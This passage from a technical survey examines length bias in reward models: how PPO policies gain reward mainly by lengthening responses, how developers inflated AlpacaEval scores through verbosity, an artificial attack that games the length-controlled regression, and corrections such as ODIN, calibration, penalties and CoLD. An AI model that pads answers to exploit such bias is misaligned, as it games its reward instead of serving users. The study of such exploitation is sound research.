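A token's weight wᵢ is the absolute value of its influence divided by the sum of these values for its step. If the step's score is R_s, the token receives R_s(1 + 0.5wᵢ), which GRPO adds to the advantage from the final answer. Every token gets the full step score plus a small bonus or penalty, so the total for a 50-token step rises from 50R_s to 50.5R_s. The total also grows with the number of tokens, so the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged doesn't apply.

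Wu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and on questions about images, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. It improved on ordinary GRPO on every benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, they also varied parts of the reward and averaged accuracy over seven sets of problems:

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Final answer and step scores | 50.6 |
| With token weights | 53.8 |
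| With signed token weights | 52.6 |
| With token weights, using the end-of-response token as the null token | 50.3 |

Token weights added 3.2 points to what the step scores achieved, a large gain for a small change in the reward. But results from the signed version cast doubt on whether the gain came from locating good and bad text. That version rewards tokens that raised the step's score and penalises those that lowered it, which should work better if the signs are correct, yet accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative terms within a step may have been out of balance. The choice of null token mattered even more, since an unsuitable one removed the whole benefit of the token weights.

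In a separate test on mathematics and programming, Wu and colleagues' method averaged 40.7%, compared with 36.0% for PRIME. But PRIME learns only from final outcomes, while their method uses a process reward model already trained to judge individual steps. Replacing that model with two alternatives lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 53.8% to 52.4% with one and 50.0% with the other, so the quality of the step scores mattered about as much as how they were divided among tokens.

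## Measurements of length bias in reward models

A final-token reward model scores a response once, at its last token, so an extra token does not automatically raise the score. The model can still learn to favour long responses, because its internal state at that token reflects the response's length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on this state to distinguish verbose answers from concise ones. In four of five reward models, the classifier would rank a random verbose answer above a random concise one at least 99.6% of the time, and in the fifth 84% of the time. The output layer that produces the score is also linear, so it can use the same pattern to reward length.

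Training on preference data raises a reward model's weight on length if annotators choose the longer response more often than the rest of the model predicts. In a model that sums token rewards, a constant added to every token's reward increases for the same reason.

### How much of PPO's gain comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first detailed study of this effect. They trained Llama 7B reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, with the more upvoted answer in each pair labelled as chosen. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, one of them from a prompt that asked for a worse response.

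| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen response is longer (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Reward model accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 80 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, calculated the correlation within each set and averaged the results. A small imbalance in the data can produce strong correlations because a correlation measures how consistently the reward rises with length, not how steeply. A reward model that could use only the relative length of two WebGPT answers should score the longer one higher by log(0.557 / 0.443), or about 0.23. If a model has learned little else, even a small reward for length can dominate its scores.

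The reward model's behaviour during training supports this explanation. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair, and for most pairs it stayed near zero. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, including in most of the pairs it confidently got wrong.

Data imbalance is only part of the cause. Discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses were chosen equally often reduced the correlation on RLCD only from 0.67 to 0.62. Other features that raise the reward, such as detail, may also make a response longer. The direction of the bias also depends on what annotators judge. A reward model trained on harmlessness labels had a correlation of about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless.

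PPO training made responses longer on all three datasets, most on WebGPT, where the mean rose from 100 to 230 tokens. To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins. They measured the change in reward within each bin and averaged the changes, weighting each bin by its number of responses.

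| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among responses of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |

On WebGPT and Stack, few responses from before training were as long as those from after it, so these estimates are less reliable. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the shares were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's share may be high partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length before training. The method also counts any gain from useful content that takes more words to express as a gain from length.

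Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length,

R(y) = 1 − | |y| / L − 1 |,

where |y| is the response's length in tokens and L is a target length. The reward is highest when the response has exactly L tokens. A panel of language models compared each policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The table gives win rates, with mean lengths in tokens in brackets.

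| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward reproduced six of the eight points gained on WebGPT and all of the gain on the other two datasets. The judges' preference for long text can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight samples was even longer but won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its responses with more description.

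The two policies may have learned different behaviour despite their similar win rates. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the learned reward produced responses almost twice as long as those of the policy trained on the length reward. But a win rate of this kind is too coarse to show that a reward model has learned more than a preference for length.

### Correlations across prompts and within them

Later studies measure length bias in several ways, and the results can disagree even about its direction. The simplest measure is the pooled correlation, which combines responses to many prompts and correlates their rewards with their lengths. The within-prompt correlation, which Singhal and colleagues used, compares only responses to the same prompt. In this invented example, the two have opposite signs:

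| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Italy?" | 20, 40, 60 | 2, 1, 0 | −1 |
| "Explain how a bill becomes law" | 300, 320, 340 | 6, 5, 4 | −1 |
| Both prompts pooled | all six | all six | +0.88 |

The reward model prefers the shortest answer to each question, but it gives higher scores overall to answers to the question that needs long ones, so the pooled correlation between length and score is +0.88. This correlation is partly arbitrary, because preference training does not determine the constant added to all the scores for a question. Subtracting 8 from every score for the question that needs long answers changes no preference, but it changes the pooled correlation to −0.96.

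Best-of-N and GRPO's within-group normalisation both compare responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is more relevant to them than the pooled correlation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a correction that cut the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 while the within-prompt correlation grew slightly in magnitude.

The within-prompt correlation between reward and length does not measure how much reward an extra 100 tokens brings, and it depends on which model wrote the responses. If that model's longer answers are also more complete, a reward model that rewards completeness and ignores length will still have a positive correlation.

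### Accuracy on pairs and rewritten responses

Another approach is to measure accuracy on labelled pairs whose two responses have about the same length. Length then cannot predict the label, so the result shows whether the reward model can judge qualities other than length. It does not show how the model scores responses when their lengths differ, which is when a length bias would matter.

A complementary test splits the pairs by which response is longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applies this test to three reward models on RewardBench.

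| Reward model | Preferred response longer (%) | Preferred response shorter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, 7B | 95.1 | 77.9 |
| GRM, 2B | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| INF, 70B | 96.7 | 95.7 |

The 17-point gap probably comes from a bias in FsfairX rather than from one group of pairs being harder, because the other two models did about equally well on both groups.

A small gap on this benchmark does not rule out a preference for style. RM-Bench gives the more polished style to the better response in its easy split and to the worse response in its hard split. GRM's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the easy split to 45.7% on the hard one, and INF's fell from 92.8% to 52.4%. Length and formatting change together in these pairs, so the drop cannot be attributed to length alone.

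Rewriting a response to make it longer or shorter comes closest to an experiment, because the researcher changes the length and tries to keep the content fixed. But no rewrite changes only length. Padding makes an answer harder to read, shortening may remove a useful explanation, and the rewriting model may introduce mistakes.

### Recent open reward models

Fein and colleagues applied the rewriting test to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, they took a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), both by Llama 3.1 8B. They had the same model rewrite the correct solution with more explanation, which raised its average length to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

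The tests covered an older reward model, based on DeBERTa, and four recent ones whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. The table also gives the pooled correlation on RewardBench 2 and the within-prompt correlations among 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval and GSM8K.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise (%) | Accuracy, verbose (%) | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
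|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

DeBERTa has the classic bias towards longer text. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% accuracy on the verbose versions mostly reflects that bias. The four recent models have the opposite bias. Verbosity lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points because they often scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data.

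Some of the penalty may be deserved, since the rewrites could contain new errors and a reader might reasonably prefer the concise version of a correct solution. Fein and colleagues accept this and require only that a reward model not choose a wrong answer over a right one because of verbosity alone.

The overcorrection does not show up in the correlations. All five pooled correlations are positive, and the within-prompt correlations on GSM8K are close to zero for the four recent models. One possible reason is that ordinary samples vary only moderately in length, while the rewrites were almost three times as long as the originals. Moderate differences in length could have no effect on a reward model's scores even if much larger increases lower them.

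### When a longer answer is better

These measures cannot determine how much reward a longer answer should get. A worked example makes an explanation longer but may also improve it, in which case an accurate reward model will score it higher.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) study length bias with GPT-4 as the judge. They divide response quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the response. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is higher when the text is harder to predict from the prompt.

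One experiment changed desirability while keeping information mass about the same. A response pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, despite being much longer. Responses padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Another experiment used prompts that asked for concise or detailed responses without restricting quality. Detailed responses beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. Since length alone did not help, GPT-4 was rewarding something that usually comes with length.

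This does not prove that the preference for detail was justified. Conditional entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, and an irrelevant fact can be as unpredictable as a useful one. In one of the paper's examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while human voters preferred a shorter one.

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares each response with a reference answer of similar length. They used it to check how much of DPO's apparent benefit came from longer responses. DPO still improved the models they tested, but by less than on the original AlpacaEval. However, if one model's answers are longer because they cover points that another model leaves out, matching lengths gives the first model no credit for the extra coverage.

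People also tend to choose longer answers, as the WebGPT labels show. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original AlpacaEval did not control for length because human annotators had similar biases in the data its designers analysed. This became a problem once developers competed on the leaderboard, because they could raise a model's score by making it more verbose.

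### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues correct for length by regression. They ask what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. For a response from model m and one from baseline b to instruction x, they fit

P(m wins) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh( (len_m − len_b) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x ).

The θ terms represent each model's general ability, and the last term accounts for the difficulty γ_x of the instruction. In the middle term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect, which they estimate separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the middle term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

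Suppose the other terms add up to 0.2, φ is 0.8 and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The predicted probability of winning is 69% with the length term and 55% without it.

The correction makes AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may also have a length bias.

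The regression can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length and predicted good results at equal length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. The attack is artificial, but the regression may make the same error whenever a model's short answers are bad for some reason other than length.

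### Length-controlled rewards

Reward-model scores can also be controlled for length. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) used the reward model ArmoRM, whose developers had tried to reduce its length bias. Matrenok et al. found that the bias returned on responses unlike those used for that correction, so they report a length-controlled reward alongside the original.

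For each prompt, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of reward and length among the reference model's responses. They use these to standardise the rewards and lengths of the trained policy's responses, then fit a straight line with slope k to the results. The corrected reward is

R_LC(x, y) = R(x, y) − k σ_R(x) (|y| − μ_L(x)) / σ_L(x),

where μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the reference lengths and σ_R is the standard deviation of the reference rewards. With k = 0.3, a response two standard deviations longer than average loses 0.6 standard deviations of reward.

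Standardising by prompt avoids the main fault of pooled correlations, which is that questions that need long answers look like evidence of bias. But each policy has its own slope, so two policies can receive different corrections for the same response. If a policy's longer responses earn less reward, k is negative, and the formula adds reward to every response that is longer than average.

This probably happened in one of the Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) paper's comparisons, which used Llama 8B trained on UltraFeedback. QRPO trains the policy on reward-model scores instead of preference pairs.

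| Method | Original reward | Length-controlled reward | Raw win rate, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1491 | 0.1493 | 34.3 | 39.4 |
| SimPO | 0.1539 | 0.1535 | 39.2 | 47.0 |
| QRPO | 0.1504 | 0.1556 | 65.6 | 49.8 |

SimPO has the highest original reward, and QRPO has the highest corrected reward. QRPO's raw win rate is far above its length-controlled win rate, which suggests that the model trained with QRPO wrote long responses. If these were also longer than the reference model's, the correction could raise QRPO's reward only because ArmoRM tended to score the trained model's longer responses lower. The correction treats that tendency as bias, but the longer responses may have been worse.

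## Methods that remove length bias from reward models

Most corrections for length bias treat a reward model's score as the sum of two parts,

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(|y|),

where q is the quality of response y to prompt x, and b is a bonus that depends only on the response's length |y|. The aim is to recover q. The scores alone can't do this, because moving any function of length from b to q leaves every score unchanged. Each method therefore needs a further assumption, most often that good responses are no longer, on average, than bad ones. Developers can apply such an assumption to the training pairs, the network, the finished scores or the reward that the policy receives.

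### Balancing and adding training pairs

If annotators usually chose the longer response, length predicts the label. The direct remedy is to discard pairs until it no longer does. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) does this by grouping pairs by length difference into bins 10 tokens wide. For each pair whose chosen response is 20 to 30 tokens longer than the rejected one, the balanced data contain another whose chosen response is 20 to 30 tokens shorter.

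In Vicuna 7B reward models trained on WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.51 to −0.11, and accuracy on test pairs fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. Some loss is expected because WebGPT's annotators chose the longer response more often, and a model that ignores length can't use that cue to predict their labels. Balancing barely changed the correlation when Singhal and colleagues tried it on RLCD.

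Singhal and colleagues also added pairs whose rejected response was a chosen answer to some other prompt. Both responses then come from the pool of chosen answers, so neither tends to be longer, and the reward model must use the prompt to tell them apart. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *ODIN* that these changes to the data either lowered accuracy or left a sizeable correlation with length.

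### Comparing two prompts for one response

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, keep the original pairs and add new ones that teach the reward model what a length instruction means. Models learned such instructions quickly from ordinary comparisons between two responses, but often became worse at judging content. The response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model of Cai and colleagues instead holds the response fixed and compares two prompts:

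P(x ≻ x₁ | y⁺) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x₁, y⁺) ),

P(x₂ ≻ x | y⁻) = σ( r(x₂, y⁻) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Here x₁ is the prompt x plus a length instruction that the chosen response y⁺ breaks, and x₂ is x plus a length instruction that the rejected response y⁻ obeys. Suppose x asks for an explanation of tides, the chosen response has 200 words and the rejected one has 80. Adding "in under 100 words" to the prompt should lower the chosen response's score and raise the rejected one's. Training needs both kinds of pair, because with only the first kind, a reward model could learn to lower the score whenever the prompt contains a length limit.

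The length bonus b(|y|) cancels from both comparisons because the response is the same on each side. The new pairs therefore don't directly train the model to reduce the bonus, and the original pairs still encourage it. Any reduction must come from generalisation, since a network that has learned to check length against an instruction may rely less on length as a sign of quality. The new pairs also constrain how scores compare across prompts, which ordinary preference data leave undetermined.

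Cai and colleagues report that their reward models performed best across several model families and sizes, ahead of ODIN, the two-output design described below. Models trained with a version of DPO that uses the same comparisons had the highest win rates for quality and wrote shorter responses than those trained with the other methods.

### Separate outputs for length and quality

An older group of methods trains a separate output to capture the length bonus, then discards it after training. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogues and found that scores rose with length. To correct this, it trains a small reward model to learn the bias alongside a larger one that learns the true reward.

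This design is a product of experts. Each model gives a probability that the chosen response wins, and training fits the rescaled product of the two probabilities. If the models' score differences are d₁ and d₂, then

σ(d₁)σ(d₂) / ( σ(d₁)σ(d₂) + σ(−d₁)σ(−d₂) ) = σ(d₁ + d₂),

so multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the scores. Nothing in the sum determines which model learns what. The method relies on the small model picking up simple patterns such as length and leaving subtler ones to the large model.

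ODIN makes the division explicit. It uses one network with two linear output layers, or heads, that give a quality score q and a length score l. The loss for a pair has three parts:

- **Ranking:** −log σ( q⁺ + l⁺ − q⁻ − l⁻ )
- **Correlation:** |ρ(q, |y|)| − ρ(l, |y|), computed for chosen and for rejected responses
- **Orthogonality:** |w_q · w_l|

Here ρ is the correlation across a training batch, and w_q and w_l are the two heads' weights. The correlation terms push q's correlation with length towards 0 and l's towards 1. Setting w_q to zero would satisfy the last two parts trivially, so ODIN holds the size of each weight vector constant. Policy training then uses only q.

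ODIN trained Vicuna 7B on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The chosen response was longer in 66% of test pairs. The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, chosen longer (%) | Accuracy, chosen shorter (%) | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 86.8 | 39.3 | 0.422 |
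| Two heads, no orthogonality term | 70.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 | −0.04 |
| ODIN | 69.2 | 82.4 | 45.4 | 0.008 |

ODIN removed the correlation between reward and length while losing less than a point of accuracy, but it still preferred longer responses. The accuracies imply that it picked the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the annotators. A likely reason the preference remained is that ODIN's correlation term uses the correlation pooled across prompts, not the correlation within each prompt.

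*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also discourages the reward model from depending on length during training, using a method it calls causal regularisation. With Llama 3 8B and PPO, two versions of this method did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

### A length weight that depends on the prompt

Bu and colleagues argue that balancing and ODIN both treat length as equally irrelevant to every request. Their own design keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, the prompt analyser, which reads only the prompt and outputs a weight a(x). The final score is

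r(x, y) = q(x, y) + a(x) l(x, y).

a(x) can be close to zero for a question that needs one fact and large for a request for a detailed explanation. Unlike ODIN, the method keeps the length head after training. The extra heads add 0.75% to the reward model's scoring time.

The table gives results on WebGPT.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with length | Errors, chosen longer (%) | Errors, chosen shorter (%) |
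|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Bu and colleagues call pairs with a longer chosen response "length-sensitive" and the rest "length-neutral". But this split is based on the labels rather than on what each question needs, and any reward model that favours long responses will do well on the first group and badly on the second. Overall accuracy is more informative, and by that measure the prompt-dependent model is one point more accurate than the ordinary one. In four tests with two other datasets and two other base models, the prompt-dependent model was always more accurate than balancing and ODIN, but it was less accurate than the ordinary reward model in three of them.

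They also tested whether the analyser had learned when readers prefer longer responses. They took pairs of responses from four online forums, lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other, and measured how much this changed the reward model's accuracy. Across the forums, the change in accuracy followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than it did for ODIN. The analyser learns from the same labels as the rest of the network, though, so if annotators mistake length for effort on some kinds of question, it will learn that mistake too.

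### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores. They estimate the average score m of responses at each length and subtract it:

r_cal(x, y) = r(x, y) − m(|y|).

Their estimate comes from local regression on a large set of scored responses. To find m at 2,000 characters, the procedure has four steps:

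1. Take the third of the responses whose lengths are closest to 2,000 characters.
2. Weight each one by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance from 2,000 and D is the largest distance in the group. A response halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67.
3. Fit a weighted straight line of score against length and read off its value at 2,000.
4. Reduce the weight of responses far from the line and fit again, repeating this three times.

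Suppose the estimated average reward is 2.0 for responses of 1,000 characters and 3.2 for responses of 2,000. If a 1,000-character response scores 2.6 and a 2,000-character response scores 3.0, subtracting the averages gives calibrated scores of 0.6 and −0.2. The longer response led by 0.4 before calibration but trails by 0.8 after it, because it scored below the average for its length and the shorter one scored above.

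The method assumes that the scored responses cover all lengths densely and that the bias changes slowly with length. Its strongest assumption is that responses of any two lengths have the same true quality on average. If longer responses in the set really are better, m includes that improvement and the subtraction removes it.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. Local regression cut the average absolute correlation with length from 0.293 to 0.023, while a fixed penalty per character only reduced it to 0.209. A variant that applies the fixed penalty before the regression raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and no model lost more than about a point. According to the formula, adding the penalty should change nothing, because the local regression lines absorb any penalty proportional to length. Results with and without this penalty still differed considerably on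 AlpacaEval, so the code may combine the steps differently.

On AlpacaEval, they used eight reward models to rank 184 language models. They measured how much a language model's win rate varied depending on whether it was told to be brief, told to be detailed or given neither instruction. This variation was between 12.1% and 37.8% with the fixed penalty and between 9.0% and 11.8% with local regression. Calibration takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses.

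The curve m pools all prompts, which causes a problem when a reward model compares responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example with the capital of Italy and the passage of a bill, a straight line through all six points rises by about 0.013 per token. Subtracting it would take 0.54 more from a 60-token answer than from a 20-token answer to the same question, even though the longer answer already scored 2 points lower.

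### Removing a verbosity direction from the network

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead of its score. They take the state h at the last token for many correct answers to GSM8K problems, both concise and verbose. The average verbose state minus the average concise state, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

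h′ = h − (p · h) p.

Because the score is a linear function of h with weights w, this changes the reward to

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h).

The factor w · p, which measures how the reward model treats verbosity, is positive if the model rewards verbosity and negative if it penalises it, so the same formula corrects bias in either direction. This matters because recent reward models often penalise verbosity on these problems. The correction reduced the gap between accuracy on concise and verbose solutions without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

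Fein and colleagues tested the direction on other text by applying it to RewardBench 2. The pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa, the older model with the classic length bias. It rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, for Skywork Llama 8B. That rise is the right change for a model that had penalised verbosity, but a developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would think the bias had grown.

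They also tested best-of-64 selection, with directions fitted on separate prompts. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models. Huang and colleagues' calibration did worse on both measures, as expected from the problem with pooling. On GSM8K, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Most of the initial GSM8K correlation came from DeBERTa, so there was little to correct in the other four models.

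After the correction, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does no significant harm, but their test only rules out losses of more than five points, the spread among the leading reward models on that benchmark. The direction also doesn't always transfer, and they had to fit a new one for AlpacaEval from its own responses. Some reward models encode the same bias along several directions.

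Developers may want to correct for surface features other than length. Shinoda and colleagues, who also intervene after training, measure length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt.

### A fixed charge for length

A length penalty replaces the estimated curve with a straight line whose slope the developer chooses:

r_pen(x, y) = r(x, y) − α|y|.

The coefficient α is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of length. Huang and colleagues used 0.001 per character, so a response that is 1,000 characters longer ranks above a shorter one only if it scores at least 1 point higher before the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, at least 73% of annotators would have to prefer the longer response. At 0.0001 per character, 52% would be enough. A per-token penalty is the same as subtracting α from every token's reward.

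The same length-penalty coefficient α seldom suits two reward models, because their scores have different scales. In Huang and colleagues' ranking test, the same coefficient had no effect on one reward model and made another's rankings worse. The coefficient that removes the linear correlation is Cov(r, |y|) / Var(|y|), the slope of the regression line of reward on length. The ODIN paper points out that the covariance changes as the policy's responses change, so a constant α can't keep the correlation at zero during training.

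R-DPO, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, brings the same charge into DPO. If the policy maximises r(x, y) − α|y| with the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + α|y| + β log Z(x).

Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

L = −log σ( Δ + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) ),

where Δ is the difference between the two responses' scaled log-ratios, as in DPO. With α = 0.01 per token, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a lead of 1. When Δ is 0, the model already gives it a 73% chance of winning, and the gradient has a strength of 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.73. Training therefore learns more from short responses that won than from long ones.

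### Penalties compared with preference feature preservation

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares both penalties with a method that doesn't measure length. The setting is online preference learning, in which a policy repeatedly generates pairs of responses, a reward model labels them, and the policy is trained on the labelled pairs with DPO. Each round can strengthen any preference reflected in the labels.

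PFP tries to keep the mix of human preferences constant across training rounds. GPT-4o first infers which features explain each human choice, such as clarity in style or depth in information. A classifier then assigns features to new prompts, and an adjustment makes their overall frequencies match the human data. A language model turns the features into instructions that the policy follows when writing responses. Without the adjustment, the classifier would have assigned depth to 82% of prompts, compared with 65% in the human data. The adjustment lowered this to 61%, which helps to explain why the method limits length.

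The table shows Mistral 7B after four rounds.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Mean length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 13.13 | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 12.19 | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| Iterative DPO with R-DPO | 13.07 | 1,613 | 6.80 |
| SPA | 14.23 | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| PFP | 15.24 | 1,187 | 6.88 |

PFP has the best scores and the shortest responses, but the comparison with the penalties is uneven. PFP builds on SPA, which labels pairs with the policy's implicit rewards, whereas iterative DPO uses a separate reward model. PFP also started from a model that wrote shorter responses, averaging 1,135 characters rather than 1,409. This gap accounts for about half of the final difference in length between PFP and iterative DPO.

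The penalties were also unlikely to work, because Kim and colleagues chose each coefficient after one round, when differences in length were still small. Penalties of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 gave mean lengths of 1,433, 1,406 and 1,414 characters, compared with 1,418 without a penalty. For R-DPO, a coefficient of 0.1 gave 1,519 characters and 0.01 gave 1,385. In both cases the largest penalty produced the longest responses, the opposite of its intended effect. The results show that these penalties can fail in practice, but they do not show that a well-tuned penalty would fail.

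### Length bias in process reward models

A process reward model can also favour long steps. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened steps in mathematics solutions by repeating text or having a language model rewrite them more verbosely. The meaning stayed the same, but the longer steps received higher scores.

CoLD combines a length penalty with a bias estimator, a second network that learns which features of a step go with length. Random noise in the estimator's input makes it harder for it to learn whether the reasoning is correct. With r for the original score of a step, between 0 and 1, B for the estimator's output after a logistic function and ℓ for the step's length, the corrected score is

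r\* = rB − cB − αℓ = (r − c)B − αℓ,

where c and α are constants. In the full version, the two networks train together. One part of the loss makes rB predict whether a step is correct, another pushes r towards no correlation with length, and a third pushes the estimator towards a strong one.

Zheng and colleagues present cB as the part of the score due to length, but the formula doesn't always lower the scores of verbose steps. If B rises with length, a larger B raises the corrected score of any step with r above c. With c = 0.5 and r = 0.9, raising B from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the first term from 0.24 to 0.36. The loss also rewards a strong correlation with length, whether positive or negative, so B could fall as length rises. In some cases, only the penalty αℓ is certain to lower the score of a longer step.

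The table compares CoLD with earlier corrections adapted from whole-response reward models. The results are for best-of-16 selection on solutions by Llama 3 70B, with each solution judged by its lowest-scoring step.

| Correction | MATH500 accuracy (%) | GSM-Plus accuracy (%) | Mean length of selected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 71.0 | 440 |
| Length penalty | 44.8 | 71.5 | 398 |
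| Shen and colleagues' two models | 45.8 | 72.5 | 369 |
| Bu and colleagues' prompt-dependent weight | 43.0 | 72.2 | 480 |
| Huang and colleagues' local regression | 39.0 | 69.6 | 445 |
| CoLD, reward model kept fixed | 48.0 | 72.1 | 315 |
| CoLD, joint training | 49.2 | 73.8 | 258 |

CoLD raised average accuracy by 3.6 points here and by 1.1 points on solutions from each of two other models. Local regression lowered accuracy on both problem sets for all three models. It assumes that quality is unrelated to length, which is a poor fit for reasoning steps because very short ones often leave out the reasoning, as Zheng and colleagues note.

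Part of CoLD's gain may come from a new bias towards short solutions rather than from removing length bias. Its selected solutions were 41% shorter, and wrong solutions to mathematics problems tend to be longer than correct ones, so overcorrecting for length could also raise accuracy.

### The value of needed detail

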